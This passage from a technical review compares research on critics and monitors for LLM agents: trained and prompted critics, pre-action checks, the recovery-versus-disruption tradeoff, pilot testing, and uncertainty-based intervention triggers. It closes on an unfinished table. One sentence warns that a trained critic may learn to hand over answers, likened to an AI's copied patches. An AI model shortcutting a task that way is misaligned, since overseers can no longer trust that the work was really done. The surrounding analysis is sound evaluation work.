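Other experiments show that a strong model isn't automatically a good critic. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B critic without a teacher, by rewarding its critiques when the agent went on to succeed. They compared it with Kimi K3, a much stronger model that they only prompted to act as a critic. The agents answered questions that required facts from several passages, and could ask for up to three critiques per question.

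| Agent | No critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

The small critic helped all three agents, while Kimi K3 helped the weakest but made the other two worse, including itself. The small critic's advantage was less consistent on other tasks. On Wikipedia searches, it added less than one point for Qwen3.8-27B, and on customer-service tasks in a shop, Kimi K3 was as good a critic or slightly better for that agent. Polezhaev and colleagues also warn that on tasks solvable in a single step, a critic trained this way may learn to solve the task and hand over the answer, which would be the same problem as Opus's copied patches.

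### Comparing the state with the goal at every step

An agent can also make this kind of assessment without a separate critic. Before each action in the usual ReAct loop, the agent writes a thought about what to do next. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) instead prompts it to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal."

In one example, the agent has to cool some lettuce. It tries to use the fridge from across the room, and nothing happens. In its reflection, the agent writes that it is holding the lettuce at a countertop and has to be at the fridge for the command to work, so it goes there and tries again.

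ReflAct beat ReAct with all four models in ALFWorld, the simulated household. Success rose from 29.1% to 60.5% with Llama 3.1 8B, from 53.0% to 66.4% with GPT-4o-mini, from 81.3% to 83.6% with Llama 3.1 70B and from 85.1% to 93.3% with GPT-4o. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, gains ranged from zero to 5.7 points.

Comparing state and goal seems to matter, since with the 8B model, agents that stated only one of the two did worse than ReAct. But Kim and colleagues also rewrote the worked examples in the prompt. Such examples can produce much of the benefit of ReAct-style prompting, so the new instruction may not explain all of the improvement. They didn't test the method on software tasks, where an agent can't see from its surroundings whether a patch is right.

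ReflAct doesn't require a second model or a wait for the next scheduled check. But because the agent judges its own state, a false belief can pass from one reflection to the next. Li and colleagues adapted the method for use partway through a run. In their version, the agent's own model reflects once on the state and the goal, and the resulting message includes an instruction to do the same before every later action.

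### Checking claims with tools

An agent's account of its state can be wrong, and rereading the record may not reveal the error. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had models use tools to check their finished answers before revising them. The model searched the web for evidence on factual questions, and for mathematics it wrote and ran a program that returned a result or an error message.

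On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, rose by 7.7 points with web search but by only 2.3 points when the model had to supply the evidence from memory. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained nothing without search. On school mathematics problems, running the program made less difference for ChatGPT, whose accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the program's result and to 77.0% without it. The older model's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with the result and fell to 68.3% without it.

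The mathematics test also shows that revising correct answers can do harm. When Gou and colleagues let ChatGPT revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, accuracy reached 83.9%, which was 5.7 points higher than without that restriction. Most of the difference must come from correct answers that the model otherwise changed to wrong ones.

A critic in a live run must make sure its tests don't change the agent's files or data. In the version of CRITIC that Li and colleagues use, the critic works in a copy of the environment restored to the current step. It sends the agent its findings and a corrected next action, or nothing if it finds no fault. Opus also gave the agent an action to take when it had the detailed prompt, but this critic can test its claims first.

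### Reviewing an action before it happens

All of these critiques come after the agent has acted, which is too late to prevent a mistaken refund or deletion. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a critic check the agent's proposed action before the system executes it. The critic checks for three faults: invented or missing information, a breach of the rules, and the wrong choice of tool. If it finds one, it explains the fault and the agent revises the action.

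The researchers tested this on customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and telehealth, using an agent built on Qwen3-32B. They measured how often the agent succeeded in a single run, and how often it succeeded in all four runs of the same task.

| Critic | Success in one run | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 24.1% | 3.4% |
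| Qwen3-4B, trained | 31.8% | 15.9% |

The prompted critics did harm because they objected too often. GPT-4.1 rejected about two thirds of the correct actions, which led the agent to make needless revisions. Of all the actions it judged, 46.8% were correct but rejected, and only 24.0% were correct and accepted. The trained 4B critic rejected about 18% of correct actions. Its training data came from 2,500 practice runs in retail, in which other models used the known solution to label each action.

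Nearly all of the trained critic's average improvement came from telehealth, a set of only 20 tasks, where the rate of success in all four runs rose from 6% to 25%. Across the other three domains, the average rate fell slightly, from 13.4% to 12.9%. On the telehealth tasks, the same agent reached 35% without a critic when it used the model's built-in format for calling tools. Saeidi and colleagues also report 19.5% for an 8B critic, but the detailed figures are identical to those for a different pairing of agent and critic, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

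One retail task shows why checking before an action can still be worthwhile. A customer wanted to exchange a camera for the model with the most zoom and pay the difference by PayPal. An agent built on Qwen3-8B found the right camera, but made the exchange and charged a credit card before asking the customer to confirm. It couldn't change the payment method afterwards, and it failed the task in all four attempts. After the researchers trained the same model on successful runs with critiques, it asked first and succeeded in all four attempts without a critic. For an untrained agent, a critic could check before the exchange that the customer had confirmed the item and the payment method. If the critic tends to object too often, reviewing only actions that can't be undone would also give it fewer chances to do harm.

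## Deciding whether interrupting a run will help

A critic that catches real mistakes can still make an agent worse, because it also interrupts runs that would have succeeded. Whether interrupting helps overall depends largely on how often the agent fails without the critic. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) calculated this tradeoff and tested three agents with a critic that predicted failure well on recorded runs. On one benchmark, one agent's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points when the critic was used.

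### Recoveries and disruptions

Suppose a developer runs N tasks twice, once with the agent alone and once with the critic. Each task falls into one of four groups.

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | A | C (recoveries) |
| Succeeds alone | B (disruptions) | D |

The agent succeeds on B + D tasks alone and on C + D tasks with the critic, so its success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Let p = (A + C)/N be the failure rate of the agent alone, r = C/(A + C) the share of failures that recover, and d = B/(B + D) the share of successes that the critic disrupts. Then C/N = p·r and B/N = (1 − p)·d, which gives

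change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·(r + d) is greater than d, so the critic helps only if

p > d/(r + d).

Vasudev and colleagues first ran a pilot of 50 tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, with an agent built on Qwen-3-8B. Without the critic, the agent failed 89% of the time. The critic recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes. The failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 0.82, so interrupting should help. The formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or about 4.5 points.

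Suppose a hypothetical agent fails only 10% of the time, and its critic recovers the same 12% of failures but disrupts just 5% of successes. The threshold falls to 0.29, still far above the agent's failure rate. The change in success rate is 0.10 × 0.12 − 0.90 × 0.05 = −0.033, a loss of 3.3 points. This critic disrupts a much smaller share of successes than the one in the pilot, but the agent has nine times as many successes as failures.

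Comparing r with d directly is an easy mistake. A d/r ratio above 1 only means that the threshold is above one half. In the pilot, d was nearly five times r, yet success rose. The rounded figures are consistent with 150 pairs of runs, in which the critic recovered 16 of 134 failures and disrupted 9 of 16 successes. The paper's wording encourages the mistake by treating "more recoveries than disruptions" as the same condition as d/r < 1.

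An added model call can also lower accuracy, even when it corrects a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the right ones. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) compares how many answers any added call corrects and spoils. In one test, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading worked solutions from Mistral, a weaker solver. It corrected 40% of its 81 wrong answers and spoiled 27% of its 419 right ones, so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%.

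The requirement becomes much stricter as the agent improves. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time, r must be more than three times d, and if it succeeds 95% of the time, r must be more than 19 times d. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) includes a calculation in which a correction method that would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% would lower it from 99% to 92.8%. A critic that helps the current agent may therefore reduce the success rate of a better one on the same tasks.

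### The experiment

Vasudev and colleagues trained their critic from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 7,636 steps from recorded runs. The runs came from HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web browsing and other tools. They labeled each step with the final outcome of its run. On 1,372 steps from tasks outside the training set, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94.

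The agents had at most 15 actions per task. The critic intervened when it put the probability of failure above 0.6, up to three times per run. In one version, the system undid the last action and let the agent try again. In the other, it left the action in place and added a warning that the action might lead to failure. The agent got no explanation of what was wrong in either version. The researchers tested both versions with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, on 100 HotPotQA tasks, 30 GAIA tasks and 202 ALFWorld tasks, usually with three runs of each. The critic's training data included no ALFWorld runs.

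| Benchmark and agent | Alone | Undo, raw | Undo, recalibrated | Warn, raw | Warn, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA: Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA: GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA: MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| GAIA: Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| GAIA: GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
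| GAIA: MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 12.2% | 14.4% |
| ALFWorld: Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| ALFWorld: GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.0% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld: MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 16.5% |

No version beat the agent alone on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax lost at least 25 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA, even though the critic's AUROC on its runs was 0.90. The other agents' losses are less certain, especially on GAIA, where 30 tasks are too few to detect changes smaller than about 12 points.

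On the full ALFWorld test, the largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen with warnings, which succeeded in 52 of 606 runs instead of 35. This is close to the smallest effect the test could detect. Undoing a step gained Qwen at most 2.1 points. The paper's text also lists a 4.7-point gain from undoing a step as a full-test result, but that figure comes from the pilot.

### How an accurate critic does harm

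A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a good balance of recoveries and disruptions. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), which studies automatic correction of factual claims, splits each rate into two parts. For agents, r is the share of failing runs that the critic flags, multiplied by the share of those flagged runs that the intervention repairs. The disruption rate, d, is the share of successful runs that the critic flags, multiplied by the share of those flagged runs that the intervention breaks. The critic in the invented case could flag 80% of failing runs and only 10% of successful ones. If its interventions repaired 15% of the flagged failing runs and broke half of the flagged successful ones, r would be 12% and d would be 5%, the same rates used above, and the critic would lower success.

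On HotPotQA, every disruption Vasudev and colleagues found was in a run where the agent alone would have answered correctly within its first step or two. One question was which star of the television series *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*. Qwen immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The search set off further interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax gave no answer in 46.1% of HotPotQA runs with the critic, compared with 3.3% without it. Interruptions also helped in some runs. Qwen first guessed wrong when asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, but after the critic intervened, it looked up the answer and got it right.

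Even a correct diagnosis can interrupt a repair the agent would have made anyway. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors in recorded runs and found that agents fixed 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks without help, typically in two or three steps. A critic could have interrupted these repairs, but the study didn't test interventions, so it didn't measure how often one would.

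Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how the agent reacts to being interrupted, not the prediction of failure. Their results support only part of this. Using its raw probabilities, the critic intervened between 2.4 and 2.8 times per task, depending on the agent, out of a maximum of three. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, Qwen succeeded on 58 tasks without the critic, but with the critic, 78 tasks had three or more interventions. The critic must therefore have intervened at least three times on at least 36 of the tasks that Qwen could do alone. A critic that interrupts so many good runs isn't accurate enough for deciding when to interrupt, whatever its AUROC. The AUROC was also measured over steps, and Hathidara found that a score can rank steps well just by tracking how long the run has lasted.

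Comparisons with simpler rules support the same conclusion. They all used the version that undoes a step, with Qwen on HotPotQA, where the agent alone succeeded on 57.0% of tasks.

| When the system intervened | Success |
|---|---|
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| When the critic's forecast of failure exceeded 0.6 | 51.0% |
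| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's forecast of failure exceeded 0.7 | 54.0% |

The critic's timing was hardly better than random timing at the same rate. Changing its threshold didn't help either. Success ranged from 43% to 54% across six settings from 0.4 to 0.9, with no clear trend. Waiting until after step 5 to interrupt avoided some of the harm on HotPotQA, but on ALFWorld the same rule removed the gain. Qwen succeeded on 5.8% of tasks with late warnings, the same as without interruptions, and on 4.3% with late undoing.

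Changing the message had mixed effects. The researchers replaced the fixed warning with one written by the agent's own model, using a template that told the agent to stop and try a different approach. This raised Qwen's success from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score when it ran alone, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. A larger critic with 14 billion parameters predicted no better than the small one, with an AUROC of 0.93 at best, probably because both were trained on few tasks. The researchers didn't try the larger critic on live runs.

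### What perfect prediction would gain

If the critic intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, d would be zero and the gain would be p·r. Vasudev and colleagues calculated this ceiling for HotPotQA, using recalibrated forecasts and the version that undoes a step. They also calculated the gain from running each task twice and always keeping the better attempt. In the table, the loss from disruptions is the ceiling minus the actual change.

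| Agent | Gain with perfect prediction | Loss from disruptions | Actual change | Gain from the better of two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +7.7 | −10.0 | −2.3 | +11.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | +4.7 | −6.3 | −1.6 | +6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | +4.0 | −29.5 | −25.5 | +11.0 |

Perfect prediction would add only 4 to 8 points. MiniMax lost about seven tasks for every one it recovered, close to the paper's reported ratio of 7.3. But the pooled counts in the paper's appendix show 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax, which would have left its success rate almost unchanged, so the r and d values listed there for each agent are best ignored.

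Both ceilings count a task as solved if either of two runs succeeds. The perfect-prediction ceiling combines a run without the critic and a run with it, while the two-attempt ceiling combines two ordinary runs. The two-attempt ceiling is higher because a fresh attempt rescued more failures than an interrupted one (26% against 18% for Qwen, and 31% against 11% for MiniMax). The perfect-prediction ceiling is low because of how the critic intervenes, so a better correction would raise it.

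Choosing among finished attempts also means that a second attempt can't spoil the first. The potential gain is large for agents whose results vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. For another, the rates were 63.5% and 76.2%.

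These figures hold only if there is a way to pick the successful attempt, and every extra attempt requires a full run. When Vasudev and colleagues let their critic choose between two attempts with different outcomes, it was right in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen, but these are too few cases to judge the critic by.

There is better evidence that a finished run is easier to assess. *Last Step Matters* tested agents on three sets of difficult research questions. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run, but no more than 0.60 halfway through. One reason is that agents often abandon a line of search, so low confidence halfway may concern a path they are about to leave. For both models and all three benchmarks, restarting after a finished run with low confidence gave higher accuracy than pausing to reflect during the run, with a similar number of steps.

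That result may not hold for work that changes files or data. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions constrain later ones, three models' confidence halfway through had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. Restarting also requires a reset, which may be impossible outside a benchmark.

### How far the negative results reach

The critic in *The Intervention Paradox* was a small outside model, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that assess their own work. Its interventions were also crude. *RIPPLE* (2026), a method for training coding agents to recover from mistakes, tested the effect of a critique's content by restarting agents from identical partial runs. Compared with no critique, a specific diagnosis raised the rate of recovery within eight turns by 23.1 points. A generic critique of the same length and style raised it by 2.2 points, and a fluent but wrong diagnosis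 lowered it by 14.2. A bare warning resembles the generic critique, so estimating r from bare warnings probably gives too low a value for a good critic.

The short length of the runs also matters. A critic that interrupts a 15-action run three times affects a fifth of its decisions, and many HotPotQA runs could have ended at the first step. Interrupting an agent that has made five useless edits by step 39 can do less harm. The critics that Gandhi and colleagues trained improved all six of their coding agents. This fits the formula, since those agents failed at least 78% of tasks on their own and the critics gave specific guidance.

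### The pilot test

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning a critic on. With one addition, the procedure is:

1. Fix the agent, the critic, its threshold and the form of the intervention. Choose tasks that resemble the real work.
2. Run every task with the agent alone and again with the critic, under the same conditions.
3. Run every task with the agent alone a second time, as a placebo.
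4. Count the recoveries and disruptions, and calculate p, r and d.
5. Use the critic only if p is above d/(r + d) by a safety margin.

The placebo comes from robotics research. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested a system that takes over a simulated robot arm when it stalls. The system clearly helped on one of four tasks. On that task, 63.5% of failed runs succeeded when rerun with the correction, but 43.2% also succeeded when rerun without it, so about two thirds of the apparent recoveries were luck. Some successful runs also fail when rerun, which looks like disruption. On average these failures cancel out the lucky recoveries, so luck inflates r and d without biasing the net change.

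The role of luck varies by agent. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web-development agents, 11.5% of tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs with the same model and settings. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got identical scores on 48 of 50 desktop tasks across five runs.

Fifty tasks leave a lot of uncertainty, mostly in the rate estimated from the smaller group. If an agent fails 45 of 50 tasks, d is estimated from only five successes. Suppose the critic disrupts three of those and recovers five of the 45 failures. The 95% intervals are then 0.15 to 0.95 for d and 0.04 to 0.24 for r, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.96. If the critic happened to disrupt none of the five, d and the threshold would both be zero, and the critic would look safe for any agent. Reitich avoids this by adding one half to the count of disruptions and one to the count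 of successes, which would make d 0.08.

The ALFWorld pilot's estimates were also uncertain, even with about 150 pairs of runs. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.30 to 0.80 for d and about −2 to +11 points for the gain of 4.7 points. Narrowing the interval for the gain to ±3 points would take about 740 pairs. On one task, the result of Sheng and colleagues' check changed from against intervention after 324 pairs to marginally in favour after 972.

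The pilot's gain can't confirm the formula, because r and d come from the same runs and the formula must therefore reproduce that gain. The full ALFWorld test is a fairer check. Qwen failed 94.2% of the time there, so the pilot's r and d imply that undoing a step would add about 8 points. Undoing a step did help, but by 2.1 points at most.

Rates from a pilot are even less reliable when the mix of tasks changes. On Reitich's arithmetic problems, accuracy predictions based on these rates were off by an average of 0.8 points when the mix stayed the same, and 7.1 points when the new problems were all equally difficult.

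A small pilot is therefore better at ruling out a harmful critic than at confirming a slightly useful one. At MiniMax's rates on HotPotQA, 50 tasks would produce about 15 disruptions and 2 recoveries, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If the counts are close, the developer needs more runs or should leave the critic off.

A pilot also gives only an average over the steps where the critic chose to intervene. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) separates the risk that a run will fail from the advantage of intervening, which is the expected result with the intervention minus the expected result without it. Two runs can be equally likely to fail while only one has a mistake that is easy to undo. A critic that fails the pilot might still be useful if it intervened at fewer, better-chosen steps. Li and colleagues look for such steps by measuring the effect of intervening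 at each step of a run.

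## Choosing the step and the kind of correction

A developer whose critic fails the pilot test can still change what triggers an intervention and what correction follows it.

### What can trigger a critique

A fixed interval is the simplest trigger because it requires no judgment about when to check. The critics that Gandhi and colleagues trained ran every five or ten steps. The drawbacks are that the critic also checks runs that are going well, and that with a ten-step interval an agent can waste nine steps before the next check.

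A finished subgoal gives the critic something complete to check, like the stages in Anthropic's application builder. But a stuck agent doesn't finish its subgoal, so a critique triggered by finished subgoals doesn't run in cases like the calendar fix, where the agent needs help most.

Checking for repetition can reveal that an agent is stuck, though definitions of a loop vary. *DeLoop* (2026), a method for training agents to break out of loops, counts a loop whenever a repeated tool call returns the same observation. *TIDE* (2026) is stricter. It treats a run as a path through environment states and counts a return to an earlier state as a loop only if the agent then repeats the same cycle.

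The two definitions give different results for the calendar run. *DeLoop*'s rule would flag the run at step 16, after a single edit, because the test returned 10:30 every time. By *TIDE*'s definition there is no loop even at step 39, because each edit left the file in a new state. A practical rule might flag a run only after three identical test results.

A model can also look for repetition. *CANDID* (2026) describes a module that reads the recent steps before each action and checks whether the agent is repeating itself without progress. If so, the module adds a constraint to the agent's next prompt but lets the agent choose the action. This can catch loops even when the wording changes between repetitions, but it requires an extra model call per step.

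The remaining triggers are low confidence and a learned estimate of how much an intervention would help.

### Waiting for low confidence

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, had an agent state its confidence with every proposed action and explain its doubts. Their method, AUQ, keeps both in the context for later steps. If the confidence falls below a threshold, usually 0.8 or higher, the agent reconsiders before acting. It writes three alternatives that address its doubts, and the system scores each distinct action a by

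S(a) = (1/3) · (sum of the confidences of the alternatives that propose a).

Suppose two alternatives propose opening the fridge, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, and a third proposes opening a drawer, with a confidence of 0.9. Opening the fridge scores higher, 0.50 to 0.30.

AUQ raised success from 63.6% to 74.3% in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and from 29.3% to 42.9% in WebShop, the simulated online shop. An agent that reflected at every step reached only 66.4% and 33.4%. That agent also lacked AUQ's three alternatives and stored doubts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing when to reflect, though selective reflection may well be better.

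The paper reports that AUQ corrected 14.3% of the plain agent's failures and spoiled 3.6% of its successes in ALFWorld. Those rates would produce a gain of 2.9 points, not 10.7. The figures match a 10.7-point gain if they are shares of all tasks (14.3 − 3.6 = 10.7). In that case, AUQ corrected about 39% of failures and spoiled about 6% of successes. At those rates, it would help any agent that fails more than about 13% of the time.

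Reflection also raised the agent's confidence more in failing runs than in successful ones, and sometimes left the agent confident in an invented plan. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation". A critic should therefore give less weight to the agent's confidence after a reflection.

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, used the probabilities that a model assigns to its own output instead of a stated number. A small model proposes each action, and the system computes

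u = −(1/L) · Σ log p(yᵢ),

where L is the number of tokens in the action and p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i. The paper calls this measure perplexity, though strictly it is the logarithm of perplexity. If u exceeds a threshold, a large model chooses the action. The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice runs so that the large model would take over about five times per run.

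In ALFWorld, Qwen3-80B succeeded in 68.3% of runs alone and in 80.8% when it could hand over to GPT-5.2, which reached 78.3% alone. The whole test cost $9.22 with Qwen3-80B alone, $16.25 with handovers and about $45 with GPT-5.2 alone.

Most of that gain didn't depend on choosing the right steps. Handing over at random steps reached 77.0%, so choosing steps by perplexity added 3.8 points to a gain of 8.7. With standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.6 points, the difference could be chance in this one comparison, although perplexity also beat random handovers with other models. The handovers also came late in ALFWorld, because the small model became more uncertain as it went further wrong.

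### When uncertainty is a bad guide

AUQ and ReDAct both assume that an agent benefits more from help when it is uncertain. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in six environments with three small models. The help was extra computation to try out candidate actions and choose the best. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely.

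The correlation between entropy and benefit was positive for some models and negative for others. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, the rank correlation was −0.16 for Phi-3.5 and +0.43 for Llama 3.1. The proposed explanation is that agents are uncertain for different reasons. Trying out options helps an agent that has several workable ones, but more guesses don't help an agent that lacks a fact.

A direct test supports only half of this explanation. When the researchers added the right evidence to prompts from HotPotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the correlation rose from −0.04 to +0.31, as expected. Withholding evidence should have lowered the correlation, but it rose to +0.12.

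Their method, DIAL, learns the direction from data for each environment and model. At randomly chosen steps, it copies the environment, continues once with the agent's own action and once with the improved one, and records which did better. It then fits a simple classifier to features such as entropy and the step number. DIAL had the highest success rate of the triggers compared in 16 of 18 settings. Reversing the learned direction lowered the success rate by 23 to 37 points in three environments and by less than 3 in the others.

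DIAL can still lower an agent's success rate. In Plancraft, a crafting game, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 29.8% of tasks without extra computation and 23.3% with DIAL. Although DIAL rarely intervened there, it did so too often. The extra computation also ranked actions using the environment's own scoring function, which an agent outside a benchmark doesn't have.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the training target by training the same model on the same features to predict the benefit of intervening instead of predicting failure. In ALFWorld, this reduced regret, the value lost by not making the best decision, from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where interventions could help less.

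### Intervening at every step of 1,864 runs

To find the best step to correct in a run, researchers need to know what would have happened if the correction had come at any other step. Li and colleagues measured this in *From Uncertainty to Action*, using two agents built on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The agents attempted 932 tasks, with 400 from WebShop, 274 from ALFWorld and 258 from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. Each agent attempted each task once, for a total of 1,864 runs.

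For every step except the last, Li and colleagues replayed the run up to that point, inserted one message and let the agent continue to the end. They did this separately with four mechanisms:

- In reflection, the agent's own model compares the current state with the goal.
- In critic feedback, the critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and suggests a corrected next step.
- In stronger-model assistance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the next action and the agent executes it.
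- In memory-based guidance, the agent's own model reads the run along with a note of mistakes from earlier failed practice runs, then diagnoses the problem and names the next action.

Only the third uses an outside model, so the others are all forms of self-critique. The result is a table of about 82,000 outcomes, or roughly 11 steps per run for each mechanism. Each entry is

Δₘ(τ, t) = S(τᵐ,ᵗ) − S(τ),

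where S(τ) is the score of the original run and S(τᵐ,ᵗ) is the score after an intervention with mechanism m at step t. If a failed AppWorld run succeeds after a reflection at step 6, that entry is 1.

Within one run, the task, the agent and the mechanism stay the same while t changes, so comparing the entries shows how much timing matters. Tests of complete systems such as AUQ can't show this, because their gains also depend on what the correction contains. Luck still affects the comparison, since the agent may do better or worse when it simply continues again from the same step.

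Uncertainty helped identify failing runs. A classifier that used 14 uncertainty measures over finished AppWorld runs reached an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But intervening at a random step lowered the score of successful runs with every mechanism. The largest average drop was 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. Some of this drop is probably due to chance, because some successful runs fail on a second try.

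The measures that best detected failure were not the best at identifying steps where help works. Across the 14 measures, the rank correlation between these two abilities was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. One measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its step is correct. It was among the weakest failure detectors for Gemma and did worse than chance for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.44. Yet it was the most consistent measure for identifying steps where help works, across all four mechanisms and both agents.

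Even P(True) predicted the measured benefit only weakly. For memory-based guidance, its median correlation with that benefit across the steps of a failed run was 0.15. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because using only one continuation per entry leaves a lot of noise, which lowers the measured correlation.

Locating the mistake didn't show where best to intervene either. In recoverable runs, a judge typically placed the first error in the last third of the run, but intervention helped most around the middle. Intervening at steps judged incorrect helped less than intervening at steps judged correct. Shen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between judges' labels and the points where a run's chance of success fell.

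The best step for intervening also depended on the kind of correction. Between kinds of correction, the correlations were moderate for which runs could recover (0.17 to 0.66) but very weak for where to intervene (0.02 to 0.19). A step where the agent would benefit from a reminder of the goal may be a poor place to impose another model's action.

### A rule learned from the outcomes

Li and colleagues used the table to train a monitor called VoS, for "value of steering". It works as follows:

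1. Compute the 14 uncertainty measures at each step.
2. Estimate the benefit of intervening there, using a regression trained on the measured outcomes of both failed and successful runs.
3. Set a cap α on the share of successful runs that the monitor may disturb. For each successful training run, take the highest estimate at any step, then set the threshold so that only a share α of these values exceed it.
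4. During a live run, intervene at the first step, from step 3 on, where the estimate reaches the threshold. If the run has already finished, go back to the step with the highest estimate, provided that it reaches the threshold.
5. Insert the message and let the agent continue. In the main tests, VoS intervenes at most once per run.

With 100 successful training runs and a cap of 10%, the monitor could disturb about ten of them. The researchers chose whichever cap of 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% gave the best training score. The monitor may exceed the cap on new runs, because it calibrates the cap on past runs.

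VoS uses memory-based guidance. The table compares VoS with the triggers of AUQ, which uses reflection, and ReDAct, which uses the stronger model. Scores are percentages on each benchmark's own measure.

| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | AUQ trigger, live | ReDAct trigger, live | VoS, live | VoS, after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld: Gemma | 69.0 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
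| AppWorld: Qwen | 65.5 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld: Gemma | 74.5 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld: Qwen | 52.5 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop: Gemma | 66.7 | 67.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop: Qwen | 62.5 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

VoS improved on the unmodified agent in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. The average is 4.9 points without the two settings that used Qwen in ALFWorld, where the gains were 18.6 and 25.9 points.

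Some of the gain comes from retrying alone. To measure this, Li and colleagues went back to the same step and continued without a message. Subtracting the resulting change reduced Gemma's gain in ALFWorld after finished runs from 10.7 to 5.0 points. Qwen's gain there was still 17.3 points, but its small live gain in AppWorld disappeared.

VoS beat the strongest of five earlier triggers in 11 of 12 settings, and its average lead across all 12 was 2.9 points. The exception was WebShop with Qwen during live runs, where DIAL's trigger reached 66.0. The researchers reproduced only the triggers, not the complete systems. They tested AUQ, for example, without its stored doubts and its three alternatives. When combined with memory-based guidance, AUQ's trigger reached 71.9 for Gemma in live AppWorld runs, so much of its deficit there came from the correction rather than the timing.

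Raising the cap on disturbed successes to 100% lowered the gain in 9 of the 12 settings. Intervening once in every run helped Gemma in AppWorld but lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points.

The monitor's training target mattered less when the monitor was used during live runs than after they finished. For Gemma in AppWorld, a monitor trained to predict failure scored 69.3 when used after finished runs, barely above the unmodified agent. It scored 72.5 when used during live runs, only 1.1 points below VoS.

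### How well reflection does alone

Reflection is the closest of the four mechanisms to self-critique without outside help, because it uses no tools, stronger model or notes from earlier failures. An appendix gives Gemma's percentage-point gains when the researchers trained a separate monitor for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | AppWorld: after / live | ALFWorld: after / live | WebShop: after / live |
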